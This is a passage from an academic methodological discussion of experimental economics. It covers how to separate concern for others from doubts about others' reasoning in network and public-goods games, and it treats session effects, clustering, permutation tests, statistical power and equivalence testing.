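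Recording which players changed their choices when the opponent changed, and in which direction, would help separate these causes. Someone who deletes a link in a triangle only when she plays with people is probably not acting out of kindness. But careless players also switch in both directions, so the number of switches overstates the effects of changing the opponent.

Replacing human opponents with computers can change both how much a player cares about the others' payoffs and how she expects them to act. In some games, such as Johnson and colleagues' bargaining game, these two effects add together. In a repeated public-goods game, a player may give because she cares about the others or because she expects them to keep giving if she does. Neither motive applies when she plays with computers whose contributions are fixed in advance, as in Houser and Kurzban's experiment. The drop in giving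 when computers replace people may therefore overstate how much people care about each other.

### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment with four conditions could separate the two effects. Programs would make the other players' decisions in every condition. In two conditions the programs would play optimally, and in the other two they would repeat choices that earlier participants had made in the same position. Within each pair, the programs' points would go to nobody in one condition and to real people who make no decisions in the other. Participants would know which condition they were in.

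The table shows invented results for a triangle, as the share of participants who keep all their links.

| How the programs decide | Points go to nobody | Points go to people |
|---|---|---|
| Optimally | 80% | 84% |
| As earlier participants did | 60% | 80% |

The top left condition is like Gallo and colleagues' computer task, and the bottom right is the closest to ordinary play with people. Cooperation is 80% in both, so an experimenter who ran only these two would find no effect. The other two conditions show that both causes matter:

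- Replacing optimal choices with those of earlier participants reduces cooperation by 20 percentage points if nobody receives the points, and by 4 if people do.
- Paying the points to people raises cooperation by 4 percentage points if the programs play optimally, and by 20 if they play as earlier participants did.

The effect of each change depends on the other, with an interaction of 20 − 4 = 16 percentage points. Human-like opponents reduce cooperation by an average of 12 points across the two columns, and human recipients raise it by an average of 12 points across the two rows. These averages are a fair summary, but they don't describe any condition that participants played in.

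An interaction of this kind can come from the payoffs alone. Even a selfish player will keep her links if she is sure that a triangle will survive, because keeping them earns her 200 points and deleting one earns her 110. Kindness therefore doesn't change her decision. Now suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the triangle will collapse whatever she does, and that she would then get nothing if she had kept her links. Keeping them earns her 100 points on average, 10 fewer than deleting one. If her two neighbours earn 400 points between them when the network survives and 220 when it collapses, keeping her links raises their expected total by 90. She should keep them if she values their points at least a ninth as much as her own, so a little kindness can change her decision when she doubts that the triangle will survive.

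Reciprocity adds another complication, because a player's concern for others depends on why she thinks they act as they do. A player who expects her neighbour to delete a link might forgive him if she thinks he has misunderstood the game, but want to retaliate if she thinks he is greedy. No condition in the table captures this fully, since the people who receive the points have made no decisions and deserve neither thanks nor blame. Comparing the bottom right condition with a fifth, in which live opponents keep their own earnings, would show how much intentions matter, but it would also introduce other differences, such as a wish to look good to the people in the room.

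The bottom row also has a weakness, because earlier participants may have departed from optimal play out of poor reasoning, kindness or nervousness about one another. The difference between the rows therefore measures what participants expect of people in general, not just their beliefs about others' reasoning limits. For single rings, an experimenter could reduce this problem by having the programs repeat choices that people made when playing with optimal computers. Those choices reflect mistakes, but not kindness towards other players or doubts about human reasoning.

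Replaying earlier choices is easiest when they do not depend on what the new participant does. Ferraro and Vossler's computers could replay a list of contributions, with the earnings going to nobody, as in the bottom left condition. In the link-deletion game, the program would need a recorded choice for whatever network the participant's choices produce. Gallo and colleagues' participants saw only the current network, not its history, so the program could draw from the choices of people who had faced the same network. Networks that rarely came up would have few recorded choices.

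### What computer opponents take for granted

Any comparison with computer opponents relies on participants believing the instructions. A participant who suspects that a real person is behind the computer may be kind to it, and one who suspects a trick may not trust it to play as promised. The sealed envelopes in Ferraro and Vossler's experiment partly addressed this problem, but they could not have proved that a program would reason optimally.

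The comparison also requires that people feel no duty towards the machine or towards the experimenter, whose money they might want to save. In the four-condition design, programs decide in every condition, so feelings about playing with a machine should largely cancel out when one condition is subtracted from another. Feelings about the experimenter's money cancel out only between conditions in the same column.

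Participants also have to understand the game equally well with both kinds of opponent. A participant who knows that the computers play optimally, but can't work out what optimal play is in a ring of five, doesn't know what they will do. She may conclude that they will delete links, because 110 is more than 100. The computer task therefore removes doubts about the opponents only for people who already understand the network. Hearing that the opponents play optimally may also encourage participants to look for a right answer.

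### Playing against one's own past choices

Alternatively, participants can play against themselves. In *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010) used this method in an auction to test whether beliefs about others explain the winner's curse, the tendency of winning bidders to pay more than an object is worth.

In their auction, each bidder sees a private number, and the object is worth the highest of these numbers to everyone. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Since the object is always worth at least a bidder's own number, she never does better by bidding below it. She can gain by bidding above it if the others bid below their own numbers. If her number is 4 and she bids 7, she may beat someone whose number is 8 but who bid only 5, and pay 5 for an object worth 8. Ivanov and colleagues note that only a belief that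 others bid this foolishly could justify overbidding.

In one version, each participant bid against a computer that used her own earlier bidding strategy. Someone who had always bid 3 above her number would face an opponent doing the same. If she had a 6 and again bid 9, she would beat an opponent who had a 5 and bid 8, and pay 8 for an object worth 6. A belief that her opponent underbids could no longer explain her bid, because she knew the computer was using her own strategy. Ivanov and colleagues found little evidence that people changed their behaviour in versions like this one, and concluded that beliefs probably do not cause the winner's curse.

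The method assumes that participants remember how they bid and can see what their bids imply. Koch and Penczynski distinguish three steps in bidding: forming a belief about the others, working out what can be inferred about the object from winning, and choosing the best bid given both. A bidder who fails at the second step will keep overbidding even if her belief is correct, and she may also have had a mistaken belief before. Costa-Gomes and Shimoji object in *A Comment on "Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?"* (2015) that the conclusion rests on a misuse of theoretical arguments and that belief-based models are compatible with some of the observations.

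The method would be less informative in a triangle, because deleting a link is a good response to someone who deletes, whereas overbidding is a poor response to someone who overbids. A participant who had deleted a link because she doubted her neighbours would now face two copies of herself and should delete again. Someone who had deleted by mistake should also delete again, so the repeated choice would not show why either of them first deleted.

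### Asking people what they want and expect

Experimenters can also ask participants about their preferences and beliefs without changing the opponent. Healy (2024) did this in *Epistemic Experiments* for several two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the centipede game. He asked participants how much they valued each outcome, how much they thought their opponent valued it, what they expected the opponent to do, and what they thought the opponent expected them to do.

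Healy measured how much a participant values an outcome, such as $5 for her and $10 for her opponent, by comparing it with a lottery between a very good outcome and a very bad one. If she is indifferent between the outcome and a lottery with a 60% chance of the good one, her utility from the outcome is 0.6. If she gets more utility from mutual cooperation than from exploiting a cooperator, she isn't playing a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the dollar payoffs.

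About a third of participants reported unselfish preferences in the prisoner's dilemma, and about a fifth thought their opponent most likely had them. About half of those who cooperated were acting rationally, given what they reported. Many of the other cooperators reported preferences that made defection the better choice whatever the opponent did.

In the centipede game, Healy's measurements help to show whether selfish people pass because they expect kindness or because they expect poor reasoning, which cannot be determined from choices alone. When passing greatly increased the amount of money, a sizeable share of participants preferred to let the opponent take the larger pile at the next turn. Selfish participants passed because they correctly expected such people to pass. When the piles grew less steeply, there were fewer altruists, and selfish participants took the money immediately.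 This is good evidence that expected kindness can sustain passing among people who understand backward induction.

Healy's definition of rationality assumes that people maximise expected utility and that they care only about what each player earns, not about the choices that led to it. He calls the second assumption consequentialism. A participant who feels a duty to cooperate violates it, and Healy suggests that many of the seemingly irrational cooperators valued cooperating for its own sake. They might instead have been confused and failed to connect their choice with the outcomes they had just evaluated. The two explanations are hard to tell apart with these questions.

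Asking so many questions may also change how people play. In his talk slides, *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy (2017) called this problem and consequentialism "insurmountable obstacles". He later ran the games without the questions and found that behaviour differed in only one of eight. He also asked about the opponent's preferences and actions separately, which limits what the answers can show. Suppose a participant thinks 30% of people are altruists and 40% will cooperate. We can't tell from her answers whether she thinks the altruists are the ones who will cooperate, or how many of the cooperators she thinks are confused.

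In *When best-replies are not in equilibrium*, Wolff instead measured preferences with contribution tables. The 236 participants, who had all taken part in public-goods experiments before, played in groups of three with €20 each. They first filled in a table stating how much they would give for every combination of contributions by two others. In a later game with new partners, most participants saw their partners' tables before choosing how much to give.

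Wolff used the tables to calculate which combinations of contributions would be equilibria, where each person gives the amount her own table lists for the other two's contributions. In 60% of all possible groups, the only equilibrium was for everyone to give nothing. About 38% had more than one equilibrium, compared with the 6% that Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts. A single measure of how much each person dislikes inequality would therefore leave out much of the strategic problem these people faced.

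After playing, participants could make up to four guesses about what their partners had given. Among those who had seen the tables beforehand, about 80% had given the amount their own table prescribed for at least one of their guesses. This test is lenient, but pairing contributions with guesses at random would have produced only 52% in groups with a single equilibrium and 36% in the others. About two thirds of participants made no guess that matched their partners' actual contributions, and only 10% of groups were in equilibrium. Letting some participants press a button to see the equilibria made no meaningful difference, so the difficulty of calculating them was not the problem.

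Many people therefore acted consistently with their tables but predicted others badly. As many as a third seemed to expect substantial contributions even from people whose tables showed they would give almost nothing. They may have thought these partners would make mistakes, or hoped they would change their minds. Wolff's method treats the tables as preferences and assumes they stay the same from one game to the next. If someone's table reflects a misunderstanding, as experiments with computer opponents suggest it often does, the method counts the misunderstanding as a preference, and her choices can still be fully consistent with her table.

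In *If I Don't Trust Your Preferences, I Won't Follow Mine*, Wolff tested how stable the tables are by having 152 people fill in the same kind of table three times in a session of about 90 minutes, with no feedback in between. Participants also saw other people's first tables and estimated how likely those people were to give the same answers the second time. Wolff then used each participant's first table, and what the participant expected her partner to give, to try to predict what she gave in an ordinary two-person game.

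| Participant's own table | Expects others' tables to stay the same | Share of participants | Contributions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Yes | 30% | 72% |
| Stable | No | 26% | 50% |
| Unstable | Yes | 13% | 49% |
| Unstable | No | 31% | 26% |

For the last group, the predictions were no better than chance. People who did not expect others to be consistent were less certain about what their partner would do and followed their own tables less often. Believing that others are erratic is close to believing that their reasoning is limited, but people can be erratic even if they reason well.

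Part of the pattern may come from how Wolff made the predictions. He used only the contribution that a participant considered most likely, so someone who thought her partner was almost as likely to give €0 as €15 could sensibly depart from the prediction. It is harder to dismiss the fact that 44% of experienced participants gave noticeably different answers within an hour and a half, which makes a single table a rough measure of what many people want.

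### Estimating motives from choices

A structural model is a set of equations that describes how preferences, beliefs and mistakes produce choices. Researchers look for the parameter values that best fit the data. Goeree, Holt and Laury used this approach in 2002 to estimate altruism and error together in public-goods games.

A simplified version with Houser and Kurzban's payoffs shows how this works. Suppose a player must give either all 50 of her tokens or none. Giving costs her 25 cents and brings the others 75 cents in total. She values each cent they receive at a fraction a of one of her own, and μ measures how prone she is to error. In a logit model, which makes costly mistakes less likely than cheap ones, the probability that she gives is

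1 / (1 + exp[(25 − 75a)/μ])

A selfish player (a = 0, μ = 25) and a more careful altruist (a = 0.2, μ = 10) both give 27% of the time, so no amount of data from this one game can distinguish them.

If the experimenter doubles the others' gain to 150 cents and leaves the cost at 25, the selfish player still gives 27% of the time, but the altruist now gives 62% of the time. This difference is why Goeree, Holt and Laury varied the returns and group sizes. But in the model, people respond to the others' gain only because they care about them, and Cotten and colleagues' participants responded just as strongly when the "gains" went to computers. More decisions give a more precise estimate of *a*, but they don't show whether *a* measures altruism.

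*Resource Sharing on Endogenous Networks* (Solimine and Boosey, 2022) estimated reciprocity in networks that participants built. In each round, the 184 students, in groups of four, chose how many of their 20 tokens to share and with whom. The experimenters multiplied the shared tokens by 1.6 and divided them equally among the giver and the people she had chosen. A selfish player shares nothing. For the first 15 rounds, participants saw only how much they had earned. Then 28 of the 46 groups also learned who had shared with them, and played another 15 rounds. This information substantially increased sharing.

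The model separates direct reciprocity, in which people share with those who shared with them, from generalised reciprocity, in which people who have received a lot share more with anyone. Both estimates were clearly positive. The estimate of generalised reciprocity was lower when people could see who had shared with them, but by the most cautious measure of uncertainty the difference might have been due to chance.

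Solimine and Boosey assume that people form expectations from past rounds, respond to them with logit errors, and ignore future rounds. But the groups stayed together for 30 rounds, so a selfish person could share with a generous partner to keep receiving help. In the model, her sharing would count as enjoyment of returning favours. The information treatment has the same problem as changing the opponent, because knowing who shared makes it easier both to reward kindness and to build a profitable relationship.

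Most structural models also treat preferences and beliefs as separate. *Preference Based Subjective Beliefs* (Giaccherini and Ponti, 2018) found signs that one influences the other. The study used 288 students' choices in dictator games, where beliefs about others play no role, to estimate how much they disliked being ahead or behind. The same students then played a game in which two partners each decided whether to make a costly effort, and both earned most of their possible reward only if both made it. Students who disliked being ahead seemed to expect less effort from their partners, and those who disliked being behind seemed to expect more.

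If this is right, people's choices in a dictator game can predict cooperation because they reflect beliefs about others as well as kindness. The association that Gallo and colleagues found in Phase 1 between keeping the whole dollar and deleting links might then partly reflect what selfish people expected of others. However, Giaccherini and Ponti inferred beliefs from participants' effort decisions instead of asking about them, and they assumed that each person's dislike of inequality was the same in both games. If working for their earnings changes how much people dislike inequality, that change will appear in the model as a difference in beliefs.

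Inverse reinforcement learning, a machine-learning method, makes fewer assumptions about what people want. A researcher specifies how someone learns, then searches for the rewards that would make that person's behaviour look sensible. In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) applied this method to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public-goods games. They first grouped people whose contributions rose and fell in similar ways, even if the changes came in different rounds. They then fitted a model in which each person can switch between a cooperative and a defecting intention, and each intention has its own rewards.

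The method recovered familiar types, such as persistent free riders and steady cooperators. It also identified 21.4% of people as "Switchers", who changed intention almost every other round. Hausladen and colleagues see Switchers as experimenting with strategies, and think others should sometimes be patient with a Switcher who stops contributing, because she may soon start again. Switchers made up 41% of participants in seven-round games, 34% in ten-round games, 10% in twenty-round games and none in thirty-round games.

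The model assumes that people behave like Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of how rewarding each action is in each situation and adjust it after every round. It doesn't show why a person might estimate that contributing is rewarding. She could enjoy helping, wrongly think that contributing earns her more, or expect the others to respond. Hausladen and colleagues acknowledge that similar contributions may arise from different motives. Their Switchers also reacted only weakly to what the others gave, as would people who chose more or less at random because they didn't understand the game.

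## How many independent observations a network experiment has

An independent observation is a unit whose behaviour no other unit in the data can have influenced. In a network experiment this is usually a whole group. If the experimenter reshuffles the groups, it is a whole session (everyone who takes part in the same place at the same time). Gallo and colleagues analysed 1,501 decisions by 225 people, so they had fewer than 225 independent observations.

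### How players come to depend on one another

When four people play a public-goods game together for ten rounds, each sees what the others gave and reacts to it. One member who gives little can lead the other three to give less, so four low contributions in round ten may have a single cause. In round one, nobody has seen what the others gave, so the four contributions are independent.

Reshuffling makes the same people meet less often, but it also spreads each person's influence. Suppose people play in triangles and join a new one every round. After one round, a player's behaviour can reflect the choices of three people, including herself. In round two she meets two people who have each played with two others, so the number can rise to nine, and after round three it can reach 27. Gallo and colleagues' sessions had 19 people on average, and most participants played five rounds with others,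 so one early deletion could in principle have affected almost everyone in the session.

Fréchette (2012), in *Session-effects in the laboratory*, calls this kind of influence a dynamic session effect. A strong example comes from a 1991 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, in which players chose a number from 1 to 7 and their earnings depended on their own choice and the group's median. Any number was an equilibrium if everyone chose it. In all 12 sessions, the first round's median remained the median for ten rounds, and in 11 of them every player was choosing it by the end. A session like this gives one observation of where a group settles, however many people are in it.

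Static session effects come from something that stays constant throughout a session, such as the experimenter's manner. They can make people in the same room behave alike even if they never interact.

### What dependence costs

Suppose each of the m members of a group makes a contribution with variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two members' contributions. The variance of the group's total is then

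mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If members were independent, the variance would be mσ². The factor in brackets is the design effect, which shows how much dependence inflates the variance of an average. Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide the same information.

Houser and Kurzban had 20 people in their human condition, in five groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. With m = 4, two assumed values of ρ give:

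| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent people | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 | 15.4 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 8 | 58% |

These figures apply to a single round, or to each person's average over all the rounds. The number of independent observations can't fall below five, because ρ can't exceed 1. But five groups are too few to estimate ρ precisely, and ρ probably rises after round one as people react to each other.

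Houser and Kurzban compared the two conditions in each round with t-tests on individual contributions, which treated the 20 people in the human condition as independent. Assuming independence was reasonable for everyone in round one, and in every round for the 32 people who played with computers. In later rounds, it made the average for the human condition look more precise than it was.

### The smallest possible p-value

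A permutation test cannot give a small p-value when there are only a few groups. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns three groups to a ring and three to a star. If the network makes no difference, each group would have behaved the same on either one, so the experimenter can work out the result under every other assignment. There are 20 ways to choose three groups out of six. Even if every ring group cooperates more than every star group, swapping the two sets of groups would give an equally large difference in the opposite direction. At least 2 of the 20 assignments therefore give a difference as large as the observed one, so the two-sided p-value is at least 0.1.

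| Groups in each condition | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2/6 = 0.333 |
| 3 | 20 | 2/20 = 0.100 |
| 4 | 70 | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 2/252 = 0.008 |

Adding people to each group or rounds to each game doesn't change these limits. Cassar's comparison of network shapes, with three groups on each, could not have reached the usual 5% level in such a test. The Spanish experiment with 1,229 students had one group on each network, so the smallest possible p-value was 2/2, or 1. The Spanish data contain more information than this limit suggests, because students at opposite ends of a large network may hardly influence one another. But to use this partial independence, a researcher must make an assumption about how far influence travels.

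A t-test on three averages per condition can give a p-value below 0.10, but it relies on such averages being normally distributed, which can't be confirmed from only three.

Averaging by group or session does not always make a test more cautious. Fréchette gives an invented example with two observations in each of six sessions. The control sessions contain 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9, while the treated ones contain 4 and 10, 5 and 11, and 6 and 12. The session averages are 4, 5 and 6 for the control and 7, 8 and 9 for the treatment. Every treated average is higher than every control average, which gives a p-value of 0.10. A t-test on all 12 numbers gives about 0.16 because it includes the large differences within sessions.

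### Counting the evidence on linked rings

Gallo and colleagues clustered their standard errors by participant. This allows for correlation among one person's decisions but treats the decisions of different people as independent, even if they were in the same triangle.

The experiment had 12 sessions, two for each treatment. They divide as follows according to the stable networks that people played with one another:

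| Stable networks played | Treatments | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Single rings only | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| Linked rings only | 4 and 6 | 4 |
| Both | 3 and 5 | 4 |

The six stable networks form 15 pairs, and the same people played both networks in only three of them. These pairs are the triangle and two linked triangles; the ring of five and two linked triangles; and three linked triangles and two linked rings of four. The other 12 comparisons are also comparisons between sessions. If the people in the ring-of-four sessions were unusually trusting, or saw an unusually cooperative first game, the ring of four would appear to produce more cooperation than it does.

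With about 125 decisions per session, even a small correlation matters for such comparisons. If sessions are of equal size and ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 124 × 0.01, or about 2.2, and the 1,501 decisions give as much information as about 670 independent ones. If ρ is 0.05, they give as much as about 210. The correlation matters much less for comparisons between selfish and generous participants, because each session probably had both.

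The decisions also depend on one another within a single game. If one player deletes a link in a triangle and the other two each delete one in response, the data contain three deletions by three people, but the first player caused all of them. A network stops counting as stable after the first deletion, so whether a participant contributed one of the 367 decisions in stable networks (about 31 per session) depended partly on who moved before her.

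As in the example of sorting players by ability, the same rule distorts the measured rate of deletion, because networks that survive supply more decisions than those that break early. Recording only whether each network survived would give one result per game and avoid this distortion. Results from the same session would still be related, because players moved from one game to another.

The main finding is that people deleted fewer links in single rings than in linked ones (coefficient −1.039, standard error 0.259). In a test based on 12 sessions, the standard error would have to be about 1.8 times as large for this result to lose significance at the 5% level. By the design-effect formula, a further correlation of about 0.08 between decisions in the same session would increase the standard error that much if each session had used only one kind of network. A correlation of that size is plausible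 among people who learn from each other's deletions.

A permutation test on sessions could in principle confirm the finding. In the four sessions that played both kinds of network, swapping the labels "single" and "linked" within each session gives 2⁴ = 16 arrangements and a smallest p-value of 2/16, or 0.125. The eight other sessions offer 70 arrangements. Together, the twelve sessions allow 70 × 16 = 1,120 arrangements and a p-value as low as 0.002. This assumes that the researchers assigned treatments to sessions at random. The four sessions with only single rings also played an unstable network, which complicates the test. If people picked up a habit of deleting links there, though, it would have made single rings look worse.

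### Clustering by session

*Cluster-Robust Inference*, a 2022 guide by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, advises researchers never to cluster more finely than the level at which they assigned the treatment. For most comparisons between networks, that means clustering by session. The usual formula adds up the unexplained part of the results within each session, which allows for any pattern of dependence among them.

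With few sessions, the formula tends to make standard errors too small. Suppose only one session uses a ring network. The regression's estimate for the ring then equals that session's average, and because there is no difference between the two, the standard error is calculated as if another ring session would have given the same result. MacKinnon and colleagues write that the standard error in such cases can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. They add that no number of clusters is always enough, since the method can work fairly well with 20 similar clusters and fail with 200 very different ones.

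Running more control sessions doesn't solve this, because the relative bias depends on the number of clusters in the smaller condition, as Pesaran and Xie (2026) show in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*. Their correction reduces the bias, but with only two or four treated clusters it can produce a negative variance estimate. Lau and Li (2025), in *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test*, offer a test that is valid with a single treated cluster if the researcher specifies how variable that cluster is relative to some of the controls.

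In *Clustering standard errors at the "session" level* (2022), Kim argues that economists should usually cluster by participant instead. Kim simulated experiments with no true effect, each with eight sessions of 18 people who played five rounds in changing groups of three. The table shows how often each method gave a false positive at the 5% level when people mostly repeated their own earlier choices.

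| Response to previous partners' choices | Clustered by participant | Clustered by session |
|---|---|---|
| Move away from them | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| Ignore them | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Move towards them | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Kim's warning about clustering by session is fair, but an error rate of about 10% is to be expected when the cut-off for large samples is applied to eight sessions. A stricter cut-off should correct most of this. Clustering by participant can't be corrected so simply, because its error rate depends on how people influence one another. The last row applies to the link-deletion game if seeing links disappear makes people more likely to delete links themselves. Kim also accepts clustering by session when an experiment is designed to create strong positive interactions within sessions.

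MacKinnon and colleagues recommend checking results with the wild cluster bootstrap. The researcher first fits a regression that assumes the network has no effect. She then creates artificial data by randomly choosing, for each session, whether to keep or reverse the signs of all its residuals, and recalculates the test statistic. Repeating this shows how large the statistic can get by chance when people in the same session resemble one another.

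Five sessions allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, while 12 allow 4,096. Using six possible multipliers instead of two raises the number for five sessions to 7,776. The method can still fail when very few sessions receive a treatment, and it then usually finds too few effects. It also requires a linear regression, so Gallo and colleagues would have to replace their logit model.

### Randomising within one network

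If an experimenter gives different treatments to people in the same network, one network may be enough for a valid test. Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, worked out how to run such a test when treating one person can affect others.

Suppose ten people form a ring, and a separate coin toss decides whether each person receives better instructions. The hypothesis is that a player's contribution can depend only on her own instructions and her two neighbours'. An ordinary permutation test does not work, because changing a player's own instructions might change her contribution by an amount the hypothesis doesn't specify.

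The researcher can solve this by looking at the contributions of only a few "focal" players, such as players 1 and 6, who sit opposite each other. The researcher keeps their instructions and their neighbours' instructions fixed, and re-randomises only the instructions of players 3, 4, 8 and 9. If the hypothesis is true, the two focal contributions would have been the same under all 16 possible results of the four coin tosses. The researcher can therefore calculate an exact p-value, whatever the shape of the network or the dependence among players.

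This test uses two of the ten contributions and four of the ten coin tosses, and its p-value can't be below 1/16. Athey and colleagues note that the choice of focal players affects how easily the test detects a real effect, but not whether it is valid. The method can't be used to compare rings with linked rings, because everyone in a group shares the same network, which leaves nothing to re-randomise within the group.

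Researchers often want to know how influence works as well as how far it reaches. For example, they might want to test the assumption that only the proportion of treated neighbours matters. Tiwari and Basu (2026) developed a test of such assumptions in *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference*, but they proved it valid only for large samples, so it is less suitable for a ring of ten.

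### Changing the design

When participants in every session play on both networks, anything that raises or lowers cooperation equally on both drops out of the comparison. Six such sessions can give a p-value as low as 2/64, or 0.03, whereas a comparison between separate sessions needs eight to get below 0.05. But people carry lessons from one network to the next. Gallo and colleagues reversed the order in half the sessions, which balances this out on average only if the lessons carry over equally in both directions. They may not, since someone who has understood a triangle may find linked triangles easier, while starting with linked triangles may only confuse her.

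Many small networks that never mix, such as 75 separate triangles formed from the 225 participants, would give far more independent observations. But players who stayed in the same group for several rounds would have a reason to build a reputation, which would change the game. If each group played only once, nobody would have any experience, which matters because people kept their links in single rings mainly after practice. Practising with computers avoids both problems because it gives people experience without exposing them to one another's choices.

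Small groups can also behave differently from large ones. Fréchette simulated players who choose between two options and learn only from the partners they meet. In a very large population, one of the options dies out. After ten rounds, 2% of players still chose it in sessions of 16, compared with 17% when the sessions were split into groups of four. The small groups were independent of each other, but their results depended more on what happened in the first round. Splitting a session also does not remove static effects, because the groups still share a room and an experimenter.

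### Whether session effects are large enough to matter

Analysing session averages can make effects harder to detect, and how much harder depends on how similarly people in the same session behave. For an experiment with 1,280 observations from eight sessions, Fréchette calculates that an effect would have to be more than 15 times as large to reach significance with session averages as with individual observations. This calculation assumes that averages vary as much as single observations do, which is true only if everyone in a session behaves identically, so that there really are only eight independent observations. If all 1,280 observations were independent, the averages would vary much less, and the effect would have to be only about 1.25 times as large.

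Despite these warnings, Fréchette doubts that session effects are usually a serious problem. Large static effects are hard to find, apart from ones so obvious that a good experimenter would deal with them directly. Dynamic effects seem more common, but few are as strong as those in the median game. Careful rematching can remove some of them. In the turnpike design, which Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross used for their prisoner's dilemmas, a player's choices can never affect her future partners through other people, so she gains nothing by trying to influence them. Players can still imitate what they see or change their minds about what others are like. Fréchette thinks that in many experiments it matters more to account for repeated decisions by the same person, as Gallo and colleagues did.

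This view is convincing for games in which a player's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, such as the linear public-goods game for a selfish player. It is even more convincing for contribution tables that people fill in before seeing anyone else's choices, because each person then supplies a nearly independent observation. The link-deletion game is closer to the median game. A selfish player's best choice in a triangle depends on what she expects of the others, so if a session starts badly, everyone in it can learn to expect the worst of the others.

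## What a non-significant result says about a mechanism

Gallo and colleagues treated concern for others and doubts about others' reasoning as secondary because people's play in Phase 2 did not differ significantly from their play with computers. Such inferences are common in economics. In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald (2024) collected 279 claims from leading journals that an effect was absent or negligible. More than 72% had no qualification, such as a mention of statistical significance or the size of the estimate.

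A result is non-significant when the estimate is small relative to its standard error. The true effect may be small, or the experiment may have measured it imprecisely. Fitzgerald points out that if non-significant results are taken as evidence of no effect, researchers who want to show that an effect doesn't exist are more likely to succeed with imprecise data.

### What the experiments could have detected

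Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Economists usually consider 80% sufficient. If the true effect is ε and the standard error of the estimate is s, the power of a test at the 5% level is approximately

Φ(ε/s − 1.96) + Φ(−ε/s − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Gallo and colleagues did not report power, but their standard errors allow a rough estimate of it. In Phase 1, the coefficient for participants who had kept the whole dollar in the dictator game was 0.453. In Phase 2 it was −0.008, with a standard error of 0.185. If selfishness had mattered as much in Phase 2 as the Phase 1 estimate suggests, the experiment would have had a 69% chance of detecting it. If it had mattered half as much, the chance would have been 23%.

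As Strømland and colleagues pointed out, Wang and colleagues' sample of 72 also had very low power to detect a link between confusion and cooperation. Treating the link as a simple correlation shows how low:

| True correlation | Power with 72 people | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 783 |
| 0.2 | 39% | 194 |
| 0.3 | 73% | 85 |

With the 2,042 people in Fosgaard and colleagues' study, the power to detect a correlation of 0.1 would be more than 99%.

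A confidence interval is more informative than power because it also uses the result. It gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For selfishness in Phase 2, the 95% interval runs from −0.37 to 0.35. If people who had shared their dollar deleted a link in half of their decisions, people who had kept it might have deleted one in 41% to 59% of theirs. In Phase 1, the corresponding range is 52% to 70%, so an effect of several percentage points would fit the data from both phases.

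### Showing that an effect is negligible

The null hypothesis in an equivalence test is that the effect is too large to be negligible. The researcher first decides how large an effect in either direction can be and still count as negligible, then tests whether the true effect lies within those limits. At the 5% level, the estimate has to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside each limit, which is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between them.

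The 90% interval for the effect of selfishness in Phase 2 runs from −0.31 to 0.30. It excludes an effect as large as the Phase 1 estimate of 0.453, which is evidence that selfishness mattered less than that in Phase 2. But it doesn't exclude an effect half as large. To exclude one in either direction, the whole interval would have to lie between −0.23 and 0.23. With this standard error the interval is 0.61 wide, so it couldn't fit in that range whatever the estimate was. Even if selfishness had no effect, an experiment would need about six times as many participants, or nearly 1,300, for an 80% chance of ruling out effects that large.

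The answer depends heavily on the limits. A researcher who had seen the interval could set them at −0.32 and 0.32 and report that the effect was negligible. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) warns that it is unclear how choosing the limits afterwards biases the results. Fitzgerald recommends surveying experts or other independent people about the smallest effect they would consider important.

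Fitzgerald applied equivalence tests to 135 of the claims, using generous limits of 0.2 standard deviations or a partial correlation of 0.1. Depending on the measure and the method of averaging, between 36% and 63% of the estimates behind these claims failed the tests. In a survey of 62 researchers, the typical respondent thought a failure rate of about 11% to 13% would be acceptable, but predicted 35% to 38%. A failed test does not show that an effect is important, though, because the estimate may be too imprecise to show whether the effect matters.

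Abadie (2020) argues in *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics* that a non-significant result may be very informative when the dataset is large and there is little reason to expect an effect of exactly zero. Even a tiny effect is usually significant in a very large sample, so a non-significant result is surprising. This is a good argument for publishing such results, but it doesn't help much in interpreting one from an experiment on 225 people who influenced one another.

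### Whether the effects changed between phases

Selfishness had a significant effect in Phase 1 and no significant effect in Phase 2, but this does not by itself show that selfishness became less important. One estimate can be significant and another not even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Gelman (2019), in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, gives the example of two identical experiments with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most researchers would call the first result very strong and ignore the second, yet the two estimates differ by only 1.1 standard errors.

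Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, advise researchers to test the difference between two effects directly, but many don't. According to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, biologists who could have tested whether males and females responded differently to a treatment did so only 29% of the time.

Gallo and colleagues did not test the change between phases either, but their coefficients allow a rough comparison. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For selfishness, this is

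√(0.190² + 0.185²) = 0.265

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Change | Size of change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
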